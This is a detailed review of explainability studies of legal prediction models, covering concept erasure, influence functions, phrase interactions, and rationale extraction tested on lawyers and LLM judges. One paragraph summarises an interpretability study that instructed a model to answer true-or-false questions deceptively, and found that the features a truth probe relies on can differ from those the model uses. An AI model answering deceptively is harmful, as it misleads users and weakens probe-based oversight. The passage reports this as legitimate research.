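Staliūnaitė and colleagues started from concepts that legal experts had already named. Their main model was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, which they trained further on a dataset of 11,000 ECtHR cases. The model takes the facts of a case and predicts one of three outcomes for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The table shows its F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of an outcome's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that outcome that are right.

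| Outcome | Meaning | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The applicant claimed a violation and the court found one | 0.78 |
| Negative | The applicant claimed a violation and the court found none | 0.17 |
| Null | The applicant did not claim a violation of this article | 0.96 |

The model is therefore good at recognising which articles a case involves but poor at recognising when a claim fails. Of the 842 claims that the court rejected, it labelled 87 correctly and predicted that 580 had not been made.

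### The facts that courts cited

Before erasing any concepts, the team used two methods to examine which paragraphs of the facts the model relied on. *Integrated gradients* starts from a blank text, moves gradually towards the real one and adds up each word's effect on the output along the way. *Contrastive explanations* hide one paragraph at a time and measure how far this moves the model between its prediction and a chosen alternative, such as from "negative" to "positive". The team then compared each paragraph's importance with whether the court had referred to it in its ruling, using references that software had found in 2,770 cases.

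The correlations were tiny, between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, and random importance scores gave correlations of up to 0.045. Even a perfect ranking could not give a correlation of 1, because a court either cites a paragraph or does not, but it would give about 0.52 if courts cited a tenth of the paragraphs.

A custody case illustrates the weak correlations. A father complained that his trial had been unfair, the ECtHR disagreed, and the model correctly predicted this. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph describes a local court dismissing the father's request because he had not submitted the required documents. The ECtHR also cited this paragraph, which helps explain why the complaint failed. The second-ranked paragraph describes the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised visits, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as support for the father. The paragraph that integrated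 gradients ranked first describes an order granting him four hours a week with his daughter.

A lawyer would get little help from these highlights, but the reason for the mismatch is unclear. The model may ignore the facts that matter to courts, or the two methods may show inaccurately what it uses. Courts also mention some facts only as background. Other researchers have asked legal experts a separate question, whether they find such highlights convincing.

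### Erasing 27 legal concepts

Staliūnaitė and colleagues took the concepts from two earlier annotation projects. Ivan Habernal and colleagues had labelled the arguments in 373 decisions on Articles 3, 7 and 8. The study used seven of their argument types, including "distinguishing" and "legitimate purpose" (part of the test of whether an interference with a right is proportionate). Jack Mumford and colleagues had labelled 735 cases on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, with the factors of a rule-based legal model. The study used 20 of these factors, such as "equality of arms", "presumption of innocence" and "no unreasonable delays".

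For each concept, they trained a classifier on LEGAL-BERT's last layer, used Ravfogel and colleagues' method to erase the concept from that layer, and compared the outcome predictions before and after the erasure. They report that F1 fell by at most 0.26, that no change was statistically significant, and that some predictions improved. They got similar results with Longformer, which can read longer documents, and with a simpler version of LEGAL-BERT that predicts only two outcomes. They took this as a warning against using such models in practice, because predictions without a strong basis in legal reasoning may depend on accidental patterns in the data.

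This is not strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the 27 legal concepts, because for many of them the classifiers had found almost nothing to remove. Before erasure, the classifiers for 12 concepts had an F1 of 0 on the test cases, meaning they did not correctly identify any case containing the concept. Only four classifiers were more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues confirmed each erasure by checking that the classifier was no more accurate than this guess afterwards, but a classifier that was no more accurate to begin with would pass even if nothing had been erased.

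The test sets were also very small. The published accuracies are consistent with about 22 cases for the argument types and 32 for the Article 6 factors, so the four successful classifiers each beat the guess by only one to three cases. Three of these classifiers detected Article 6 factors: "fair", "reasonable time" and the right to defend oneself in person or through a lawyer. Erasing any of these hardly affected the outcome predictions. This is the experiment's best evidence that some concepts can be detected in the model but are not used in its predictions, though about 32 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

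### What the labels recorded

The labels cause a further difficulty. Mumford and colleagues' annotators could mark a factor as satisfied, not satisfied or not relevant. Staliūnaitė and colleagues merged the first two, so "reasonable time" counts as present whether a trial was acceptably quick or took far too long. The concept therefore means only that the case raises the issue of delay and, unlike a CATO factor, doesn't favour either side.

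If a model predicts a violation whenever a trial lasted more than eight years, erasing the concept of whether delay is an issue might leave intact the direction that encodes the trial's length. The model could then keep relying on delay, and the result would wrongly suggest that it doesn't use the concept.

The argument types have a different problem: they describe the court's reasoning, such as when it "distinguishes" an earlier case, but the model reads only the facts. At best, it could infer from the facts that the court would later argue this way. Unsurprisingly, the prediction did not depend on such inferences.

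Some of the concepts also overlap. The Article 6 list contains both "no unreasonable delays" and "reasonable time", and both "public hearing" and "conducted publicly where appropriate". Because the team erased one concept at a time, the model may have recovered some of the erased information from a near-duplicate.

### Where the 0.26 comes from

The headline fall of 0.26 seems to result from comparing different sets of cases. The published results have only one row for the model without erasure, although the two groups of concepts have different test cases. The table gives the F1 on the test cases, with the lowest and highest values in each group.

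| Erased from LEGAL-BERT | F1, positive outcomes | F1, negative outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| One Article 6 factor at a time | 0.19–0.42 | 0.37–0.43 |
| One argument type at a time | 0.29–0.30 | 0.13–0.20 |

Subtracting 0.13 from 0.39 gives 0.26, but the two scores almost certainly come from different cases. The row without erasure closely matches the Article 6 rows, while the argument types were tested on other cases, where the model may do worse at predicting negative outcomes even without erasure. In the Longformer results, the row without erasure seems to come from the argument cases instead, so the same subtraction would suggest that removing Article 6 factors raised F1 on negative outcomes from 0.15 to as much as 0.54.

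When the comparison is limited to Article 6 cases, the largest fall is 0.16, for positive outcomes after erasing "allowed to fairly examine witnesses". There are so few cases that this could reflect only a few changed predictions, and the separate set of cases used during development showed no such fall. The argument types have no proper baseline, but F1 on negative outcomes is the same for five of the seven, which would be unlikely if each erasure had a large effect of its own.

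Correcting the comparison thus makes the effect of erasure look smaller, which favours Staliūnaitė and colleagues' view. The other problems count against that view, since they could hide a real dependence on the erased concepts. The model also scores low on the annotated cases. If it seldom predicts these outcomes correctly, an unchanged F1 is weak evidence of how it reaches a correct prediction.

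A better measure would be the average size of the change in the model's output across cases, as in Zhao and colleagues' work, because F1 can stay the same when ten predictions become right and ten others become wrong.

### The choice of layer

The erasure was linear, so the activations may still have contained the concepts in a form that only a nonlinear classifier could detect. This matters less here than it usually would because Staliūnaitė and colleagues had given LEGAL-BERT a linear output layer, which cannot use such information.

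Erasing concepts only at the last layer is a bigger limitation. Earlier layers may already have combined a long delay with other facts into a signal of a violation. Erasing delay at the last layer would then be too late to remove its influence on the prediction. To detect that influence, a researcher has to erase the concept in a middle layer and run the remaining layers on the altered activations.

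### Larger models

LEGAL-BERT dates from 2020 and is far smaller than the language models lawyers use now. Nobody appears to have repeated the legal experiment on a larger model in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026), uses the internal signals of three large language models to detect when their predictions about bail decisions and statute violations are likely to be wrong. This could help lawyers, but it doesn't identify the legal concepts behind a prediction.

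Tools for repeating the experiment exist. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) goes beyond linear methods and includes an experiment on toxic language in Qwen2.5-7B. It also reports that switching to another type of graphics processor changed 232 of 1,000 texts generated by the unmodified model. Small differences between separate runs may therefore have nothing to do with removing a concept.

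Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, provide a useful design. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. Using an SAE, they identified the features that a truth probe weighted most heavily, and separately those to which the model's own answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. They then removed three groups of features of equal size in a middle layer:

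- Features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the team removed.
- Features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%.
- Random features changed 1%.

The model kept answering "true" or "false", so the changes did not come from a general breakdown. The random group shows how much change to expect from removing anything. The middle group shows that the features a probe relies on most can differ from those the model uses, even when the probe works well. A legal version would need labels for which side each fact favours, and many more than 32 test cases.

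### Tracing a prediction to earlier cases

*Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) explains predictions using past cases instead of concepts. Lawyers already argue from precedent, so they would know how to read and challenge a list of the earlier judgments that most affected a prediction. A model's only possible precedents are the cases in its training data.

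The obvious way to measure a training case's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes, but with over 8,000 cases this would take far too long. Valvoda and Cotterell used *influence functions*, which estimate how the model's error on a new case *z′* would change if a training case *z* counted slightly more:

influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The two gradients ∇ℓ describe how the error on each case changes with small changes in the model's parameters, and *H* describes the curvature of the overall training error. The influence is large when adjusting the model to fit *z* would also noticeably change its error on *z′*.

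They compared these influences with precedents in ECtHR judgments, using versions of BERT and LEGAL-BERT. An *applied* precedent has the same outcome as the new case, and a *distinguished* one has a different outcome. They defined relevant precedents both narrowly, as only the cases that the court cited, and broadly, as every earlier case in which the applicant claimed violations of the same articles.

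The highest correlation was 0.180, for applied precedents in which the court had found a violation. For distinguished precedents, the correlation never exceeded 0.020. Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the models do not use precedent as judges do. More accurate models did not have higher correlations. The model with the highest F1 (0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the model with the lowest F1 (0.64) had one of 0.137.

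The correlation of 0.180 is less impressive than it may sound, because it uses the broad definition. That definition roughly covers training cases with the same topic and the same answer, which any classifier tends to learn from. For precedents that courts had cited, no correlation was above 0.013. That number is hard to interpret because cited cases are extremely rare. There were 2,012 citations of applied precedents with a violation, compared with 643,377 pairs under the broad definition. If the correlation covers all those pairs, even a perfect ranking could not give a correlation much above 0.10.

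In the boat-paint dispute, Teska's lawyer might learn from this method that three earlier nondisclosure cases shifted the model's prediction towards Orrin. She could read them and look for differences from her client's case, much as HYPO did with *Data General*. But the influence scores would not show whether the prediction was affected by the signed agreements in those cases, the industry or the way the judges wrote. Calculating the scores also requires the training data, which a company selling predictions may not want to release.

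## Phrase combinations that drive criminal-charge predictions

Influence scores link a prediction to earlier cases, but a defendant usually wants to know which facts in her own case produced it. One way to find out is to hide parts of the text and see how the output changes. The contrastive method in the ECtHR experiment hid one paragraph at a time, so it could miss facts that matter only in combination. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead took ten phrases from each case and hid them in every possible combination. They conclude that over half of the patterns behind the models' answers are unreasonable or plainly incorrect, even when the answers are right. Their study, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows a model reacting to facts that should not matter, but the "over half" figure is much less certain because it depends on how the team chose,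 labelled and counted the phrases.

### AND and OR interactions

The method first scores the charge that the model predicts. If the charge is a single token with probability *p*, the score is log(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1 to about 73% and 3 to about 95%. For longer answers, the method adds up the tokens' scores.

Suppose the charge is robbery and the facts contain the phrases "threatened" and "took". The score is 0 with both phrases hidden, 1 with either one visible and 3 with both visible. The separate effects of the phrases explain only 2 of the 3 points. The remaining point is their AND interaction, which takes effect only when both are present:

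3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1

The general formula for a set of phrases *S* is:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here *v(T)* is the score when only the phrases in *T* are visible, and |S| − |T| is the number of phrases in *S* that are hidden. The formula adds the scores for which this number is even and subtracts the rest. For a single phrase, it gives how much the score rises when only that phrase is visible.

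An OR interaction takes effect when at least one of its phrases is visible. Suppose "robbed" and "assaulted" each raise the score from 0 to 2, and the two together also give 2. These scores can be described either as two separate effects of +2 and an AND interaction of −2, or as a single OR interaction of +2. Chen and colleagues divide every score into an AND part and an OR part, and search for the division with the smallest total strength, ignoring plus and minus signs. Here they would choose the OR description, because its total is 2 rather than 6.

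Ten phrases give 1,024 versions of a case, and each extra phrase doubles the number. The rest of the text therefore stays visible throughout.

### Labels and the reliable ratio

The team tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two legal ones, the English-language SaulLM-7B and the Chinese BAI-Law-13B. They used 100 cases from each of five datasets, three Chinese and two English, one of which consists of ECtHR cases. Two lawyers with more than ten years' experience picked the ten phrases in each case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers, including three criminal trial judges, then voted on a label for each phrase:

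- *Relevant* phrases are direct reasons for the charge.
- *Irrelevant* phrases describe circumstances that are not direct reasons for it, such as the time of day.
- *Forbidden* phrases look important but should not count, usually because they describe someone else's conduct.

An AND interaction is reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The effect of an OR interaction is divided equally among its phrases, and only the shares of relevant phrases count as reliable. The measure that Chen and colleagues report is:

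reliable ratio = total strength of reliable effects / total strength of all effects

The ratio includes only interactions above a minimum strength and again ignores their signs. If a relevant phrase has an effect of +1, a forbidden phrase +0.5 and their AND interaction −0.5, the ratio is 50%.

### Another man's shovel

In the study's main example, Andy and Bob are co-defendants who argued with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM correctly predicts "assault" as Andy's crime. The table shows how some individual phrases affect that prediction.

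| Phrase | Whose conduct | Label | Effect on "assault" for Andy |
|---|---|---|---|
| slightly injured | Andy's | Relevant | +0.47 |
| bit | Andy's | Relevant | +0.33 |
| with a shovel | Bob's | Forbidden | +0.93 |
| injuring | Bob's | Forbidden | +0.19 |
| death | Bob's | Forbidden | −1.04 |

The largest positive effect comes from the other man's weapon. SaulLM's reliable ratio is 41.5%, and BAI-Law does little better on the same case, at 44.5%. Chen and colleagues infer that SaulLM tends to memorise words such as weapons alongside charges, without identifying who did what.

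The +0.93 is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The calculation hides Andy's chase, axe and bite, as well as Charlie's slight injury, leaving only two men who deceived Charlie, and a shovel. A careful reader guessing Andy's charge from this would probably also lean towards assault.

In the complete text, the other effects can correct such a guess. The three effects of Bob's conduct in the table add up to only +0.08, although they contribute 2.16 to the strength classed as unreliable in the ratio. Combinations of phrases also have effects, so the net influence of Bob's attack could be larger. Deleting the sentence about Bob and checking whether Andy's score changes would be a more direct test.

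Such cancellation is common in the study. Positive and negative effects cancelled out more than 60% of the total strength in 14 of the 15 model-dataset pairs, and 98% for Qwen on the ECtHR cases. Chen and colleagues regard this as a flaw in itself, a sign that the judgments are ambiguous. The cancellation also means that a ratio based on total strength reveals little about what finally pushed the model towards its answer.

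### Angry words and the victim's job

Irrelevant phrases also affected predictions. In one case, Andy fights with Bob and punches him, leaving him in a coma. "Threw a punch" adds 0.79 to SaulLM's score for assault, but the irrelevant phrases "dissatisfaction" and "anger" also add 0.30 and 0.07. The model relies mostly on the right facts in this case, with a reliable ratio of 76.9%.

The study's best evidence comes from changing the victim's job in a robbery case. Two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home from work. SaulLM gives their crime as "robbery" when Andy is a judge, lawyer or policeman, but answers "not mentioned" when he is a volunteer or programmer. The model's answer plainly depends on Andy's job, which has no bearing on whether this was a robbery. Seeing this requires no theory of interactions, and a lawyer could repeat the test on a closed model by changing one word.

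The interactions do not explain the change very well. Chen and colleagues point to the combination of the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings", whose effect falls from 0.22 for a judge to 0.06 for a volunteer. But the effect is also 0.22 for a programmer, and "a programmer" on its own adds 0.20, about the same as "a judge" (0.19). One likely reason is that these effects concern only the score for "robbery", while the answer also depends on how high the model scores "not mentioned".

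The reliable ratio gives no warning either. It rises from 81.4% to 84.0% when the judge becomes a volunteer and the answer becomes wrong.

### Is more than half of the reasoning wrong?

Chen and colleagues plot the average ratios for the four models as bars without printing the values, and summarise them by saying that over half of the interactions are unreasonable or incorrect. The published ratios for individual cases vary widely:

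| Case | Kind of flaw | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punch in a fight | Irrelevant phrases | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Axe and shovel | Wrong person's conduct | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Robbery of a judge | Identity | 81.4% | 78.9% |

In further examples, the ratio ranges from 30.1% to 87.1%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a model with no legal understanding would score. Four of the ten phrases in the shovel case are relevant, so a model that gave every phrase the same separate effect would have a ratio of 40%. SaulLM's 41.5% is barely higher. In the robbery, only three phrases are relevant, and 81.4% is far above the 30% baseline. An average over such cases depends partly on which phrases the lawyers picked.

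For the case studies, the researchers also shortened the facts and then added emotional words or occupations to see whether the models would react. This is a sensible way to look for flaws, but it doesn't reliably measure how common they are in ordinary judgments.

#### Disputable labels

The labels depend on the annotators, who agreed closely. In the three main cases, for every phrase, at least 13 of the 16 chose the winning label. But some labels are questionable. In a first-degree murder case, "extremely violent" is labeled irrelevant, although the violence of an attack can be evidence of an intention to kill. In one fraud case "falsely claimed" is labeled relevant, but in another "falsely promising" is labeled irrelevant, even though the lie makes taking the money a fraud. The second fraud case has the lowest published ratio, 30.1%.

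In the shovel case, labelling Bob's conduct as forbidden assumes that Andy is not legally responsible for it. Many legal systems can hold people who attack someone together liable for each other's acts, and it is unclear from the facts whether Andy and Bob were acting together. Three annotators did consider "hit" relevant to Andy's charge.

#### Hidden phrases are unusual inputs

The researchers mask a phrase by replacing the numbers that represent its words at the model's input with other numbers, which need not correspond to any word. The model did not learn from texts masked this way, so it may handle them differently from ordinary ones. The mathematical argument that a few interactions are enough to explain a model depends partly on the model still working well on masked texts. This is doubtful when most of the description of a crime is masked.

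The researchers also trained the replacement numbers to make the explanation as simple as possible, which is partly why they found few strong interactions.

#### A perfect match proves little

The interactions reproduce the model's score for all 1,024 versions of a case, which Chen and colleagues offer as a partial guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Even a partial guarantee seems too strong a claim, because the scores would match however the model worked. The ten phrases allow 1,023 different AND interactions, which together with a starting score can reproduce any 1,024 numbers, including random ones.

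The better evidence is that only about 0.5% of the interactions are strong, which would not be true of random numbers. But the weak ones can add up to more than the strong ones. For SaulLM in the fight case, the 50 strongest interactions have an average strength of 0.078, for a total of about 4, and the other 1,998 have an average of 0.005, for a total of about 10. Many of the weak effects probably cancel out, but the reliable ratio leaves most of them out.

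Two descriptions that match the scores equally well can also have different reliable ratios. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 2, 2 and 2, if one phrase is relevant and the other forbidden, the OR description has a reliable ratio of 50% and the AND description has one of 33%. The simpler description is the one reported, but there is no evidence that the model computes the simpler one. Researchers would have to intervene on the model's activations, as in concept erasure, to find out what it computes.

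Repeating the analysis may also take some work, because the team said in an earlier version of the paper, *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), that its funding did not allow it to release the code.

#### One-word answers

Most of the strength lies in interactions between only a few phrases. Chen and colleagues argue that this challenges the belief that language models can reason in long chains. However, their charge-prediction prompt requires a one-word answer, which leaves no room to write out reasoning first. The result is some evidence about how fairly small models make quick guesses, but little evidence about newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, which was built to reason at length before answering.

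### From phrases to legal concepts

Even a perfect measurement of how phrases interact can't show whether the model responds to "with a shovel" as a dangerous weapon or only as familiar wording. The trade-secret probes leave the same doubt. To resolve it, a researcher would have to compare many cases that express the same concept in different words.

For that purpose, interactions have an advantage over single highlights, because legal concepts often change one another's effect. In the boat-paint dispute, Orrin's disclosure of its process hurts its case unless Teska has agreed to keep the secret. Suppose the score for "plaintiff wins" is 0 with both facts hidden, −1 with only the disclosure visible, and +1 with only the agreement visible. If the score is also +1 with both visible, the interaction is:

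1 − (−1) − 1 + 0 = 1

The agreement then cancels the harm done by the disclosure, as it does under CATO's factors in the program by Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues. Orrin's lawyer could compare this pattern with the law, but from two highlighted passages she would learn only that both facts mattered. If the same pattern appeared across dozens of differently worded disputes, she would have some reason to think the model had learned the rule.

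## Highlighted passages tested on lawyers and other readers

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, tested highlighted passages, or extracted rationales, for faithfulness and plausibility. The highlights that scored best on the standard tests of faithfulness failed to convince a legal expert in seven cases out of ten.

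### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The standard tests compare the model's output on the full text with its output on an edited version. *Sufficiency* measures whether the highlights are enough for the model to repeat its prediction. The researcher blanks out everything else and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlights only))

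*Comprehensiveness* measures whether the highlights include everything the prediction depended on. This time the researcher blanks out the highlights and keeps the rest:

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without highlights))

Higher scores are better on both tests. In the boat-paint dispute, suppose the model gives "plaintiff wins" a probability of 0.85 on Orrin's full account, 0.75 on the two highlighted passages alone, and 0.65 on the account without them. Sufficiency is then 0.90, and comprehensiveness is 0.20.

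These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the model's output on a blank text. If that output is 0.45, blanking out the whole text lowers the output by 0.40. Namazov and colleagues rescale both scores by that drop. Keeping only the highlights lowers the output by 0.10, so normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. Removing them lowers it by 0.20, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

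Highlights can do well on one test and badly on the other. If Orrin's account mentions the nondisclosure agreement twice and the system highlights only one mention, that passage may be sufficient for the prediction, but removing it changes little because the other mention remains.

### Wrong labels in the older data

Before testing any highlights, Namazov and colleagues had to rebuild the data. A widely used collection of ECtHR cases that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019 contains 5,263 cases labelled as non-violations. The court had examined the complaint and found no violation in only 1,143 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected the application without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. In some, the applicant had won, but the conclusion did not contain the keywords the software searched for. A classifier trained on these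 labels partly learns to recognise inadmissible applications, so its highlights would explain inadmissibility instead of the absence of a violation. A 2021 collection from the same group has far fewer errors, with 1,005 of its 1,045 non-violations labelled correctly.

The new collection covers judgments up to December 2025. It has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The experiments use all the cases without a violation and an equal number with one. Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, the model from the erasure experiment, to predict whether the court found a violation. It reached an F1 of 0.77 on the test cases, where guessing would score about 0.50.

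### How MaRC and ISR choose passages

The study compares two methods for finding the highlights. Masked Rationale Creation (MaRC) gives each token a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the token and 0 replaces it with a blank. It then adjusts these values to minimise:

−log p(prediction | highlights) + log p(prediction | everything else) + penalties

The first term is lower when the model is more confident in its prediction given only the highlights, and the second is lower when the model is less confident given only the remaining text. The penalties discourage long highlights and scattered single words. MaRC therefore has a large advantage on the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, because it optimises almost exactly what they measure.

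Flexible Instance-Specific Rationale Extraction (ISR) scores the importance of words in each case with seven existing methods, including random scoring, and keeps the highlights whose removal changes the model's output most. This criterion favours comprehensiveness but not sufficiency. Namazov and colleagues adapted ISR to return several passages per case, each at least five tokens long, because a single passage can rarely justify a legal outcome.

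### The scores on the faithfulness tests

The table shows results for these methods, random highlights and two of the methods that ISR draws on. *Attention* uses the weights the model gives to tokens as it combines information from them. *LIME* fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered versions of the text.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, highlights only | F1, highlights removed |
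|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC leads clearly on both normalised scores, but removing passages chosen at random still had 45% of the effect of blanking out the whole text. As with the masked phrases in the criminal cases, part of every comprehensiveness score may simply reflect the model's reaction to gaps.

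MaRC also looks worse on F1. Given only MaRC's highlights, the classifier did little better than guessing. Given only the attention highlights, it did almost as well as with the full text, even though their normalised sufficiency is about the same as for random highlights. The two measures can differ because F1 is based on correct answers, whereas normalised sufficiency tracks the classifier's confidence in its original prediction, right or wrong.

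Namazov and colleagues also ran a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked words from every case, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures how much worse it does. Each method removes the same amount of text, and the new classifier is trained on text with gaps. ISR did better than MaRC on this test, and attention did best. But a retrained classifier is a different model and may rely on different words. The paper describes the faithfulness scores as strong, but which of its two main methods scores as more faithful depends on the test.

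### What the lawyers saw

The legal evaluation used ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five under Article 6 (fair trial) and five under Article 8 (private and family life). One lawyer, Expert A, read only the facts, knowing which article the state had violated, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second lawyer, Expert B, then received the passages from MaRC, ISR and Expert A for each case, without the surrounding text. Expert B judged whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were sufficient for a lawyer to infer one. This judgment did not test whether the passages were sufficient for the model to repeat its prediction.

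ISR's highlights failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven, mainly because many were hardly readable. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about the ownership of a flat and an eviction, ISR returned 25 fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on" and "sold the". Expert B dismissed them as random words.

All 25 of these fragments contain a full stop, and 14 run across the number of a new paragraph. This may be a quirk of the scoring methods, but the fragments could also be faithful in a narrow sense. A language model can gather information about a sentence in its activations for the full stop at the end, so the classifier's prediction might depend on those positions. The highlights would then show where the information was stored, but not the information itself, which a lawyer needs.

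MaRC's passages are longer and easier to read, but they can leave out the central fact. *Vassallo v. Hungary* concerns a father whose wife took their children from Spain to Hungary. For this event, MaRC highlighted "ibiza alone . b . went to hungary", which leaves out the children and her plan to stay. Expert A marked the whole passage, from the family's life in Spain to the Hungarian courts' orders to return the children.

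Across the ten cases, MaRC marked about 31% more text than Expert A (5,183 tokens compared with 3,959), so the amount of highlighting does not explain the difference. MaRC split its text into 168 pieces, compared with 91 for Expert A. Expert A's passages also kept events in order, which matters particularly under Article 6, where the complaint may be that a trial took too long.

Some of MaRC's highlights were useful. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, a dispute over a flat that began in 1999, they include several hearings postponed because the defendant did not appear, which a lawyer looking for unreasonable delay would want to see. Some of the dates that Expert B called irrelevant might also matter in such a case, but only if the reader can tell what happened on them.

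### How much rests on one lawyer

If the ten cases were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. MaRC and ISR differ by only two cases, which is too few to conclude that lawyers would find MaRC more convincing. Namazov and colleagues explain that they didn't cover more cases because the expert work cost thousands of euros.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes Expert A's passages as far more sufficient than the machine's but doesn't report how many of Expert A's ten sets Expert B accepted. If Expert B had rejected four of them, for example, MaRC's seven failures would look much less damning. Expert B could probably also tell which passages came from a machine, because in the published examples the machine's text is in lower case, with stray spaces and markers in place of some characters, whereas Expert A's text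 looks normal. Restoring the original formatting would have been an easy improvement.

Some evidence suggests that the verdict wasn't just one person's taste. In an earlier round, the team's legal experts judged individual highlights from five other cases, this time with access to the context. By majority vote, only 13 of MaRC's 159 highlights and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The experts' agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed reasonably well that most of the highlights were bad, although it is easier to agree about broken fragments than about which facts justify a judgment.

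Experts may well choose different passages. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of disagreements over rationales for ECtHR outcomes, instructed its annotators to work out how the facts fit together in the context of each judgment. It also reminded them that the court's descriptions of facts are not objective. Two careful lawyers could follow these instructions and mark different paragraphs, because one thinks the case depended on the length of a trial and the other on the state's excuse for it. A low match with one lawyer's passages is therefore weak evidence against a set of highlights. Expert B's evaluation partly avoids this problem, because Expert B judged whether the passages made a case for a violation, not whether they matched Expert A's.

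### Language models as substitute judges

Cheaper judges would allow much larger studies, so Namazov and colleagues gave all 30 sets of passages to three open language models: Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B. They compared the models' verdicts with Expert B's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

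A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Llama's kappa was 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient, Mixtral's was 0.22 and Gemma's was −0.03. With only 30 sets, even Llama's true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71. Showing the models Expert B's verdicts on four other cases helped Gemma but not Llama.

Agreement on whether the passages supported a violation was lower still, but the comparison is partly unfair because the models and Expert B had different questions to answer. Under the published prompt, the models had to judge whether the passages connect the article to the facts of the case, while Expert B had to decide whether they supported a violation. An eviction may well fall under Article 8, which also protects the home, without violating it, so a model could answer its question correctly and still disagree with Expert B.

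The models sometimes agreed with one another much more than with the lawyer. In one version of the sufficiency task, Gemma and Mixtral had a kappa of 0.87 with each other but only about 0.20 with Expert B. A developer who used several language models to check highlights could easily be misled by their agreement. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones might do better, but that would also need testing against lawyers.

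### Whole paragraphs and newer models

The obvious way to avoid broken fragments is to highlight whole paragraphs, as Chalkidis and colleagues had already done for ECtHR cases in 2021. The court already divides its judgments into numbered paragraphs, and a lawyer could at least read the highlighted ones, so much of Expert B's criticism would no longer apply.

Readable passages can still be the wrong ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues scored whole paragraphs and found almost no correlation between the scores and which paragraphs the courts cited. Long highlights are also less specific. If a paragraph describes both a late hearing and a missing lawyer, highlighting it doesn't show which of these affected the prediction.

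LEGAL-BERT's age also limits the conclusions. It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the team had to split each judgment into chunks and combine them. They also tried two other models, including the more recent ModernBERT, but LEGAL-BERT predicted outcomes better. Today's much larger models might produce better or worse highlights.

The experiment by Namazov and colleagues supports the conclusion that these highlights do not give a lawyer adequate grounds for the predictions. It does not establish their broader conclusion that current systems lack genuine legal grounds. The classifier may be relying on legally irrelevant patterns, in which case poor highlights are a useful warning, but it may also be using relevant facts that the highlighting methods fail to show.

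### Do highlights help people work?

Even a lawyer who finds highlights convincing may not make better decisions with them. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of this. Its system predicted case outcomes and highlighted the text to which it gave the most attention weight. The 61 participants, both novices and experts, had to decide a legal issue. The highlights did not demonstrably make them faster or more accurate. According to Ashley's commentary in Villata, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, participants had trouble seeing how the highlighted text related to the issue. A test with 61 people could easily miss a small benefit, but this difficulty suggests that adding participants would not have solved the main problem.

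Highlights seem more useful when the reader already knows what to look for. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, studied editors at Thomson Reuters who check machine-written summaries of new court cases. Attention-based highlights showed which parts of a case the summary had drawn on, and the median time saved was 37%. Only two editors took part, each with more than ten years' experience of the editorial tool. Their task was also easier to support than outcome prediction, because an editor who finds the relevant allegation can compare it with the summary without needing to know why it matters legally.

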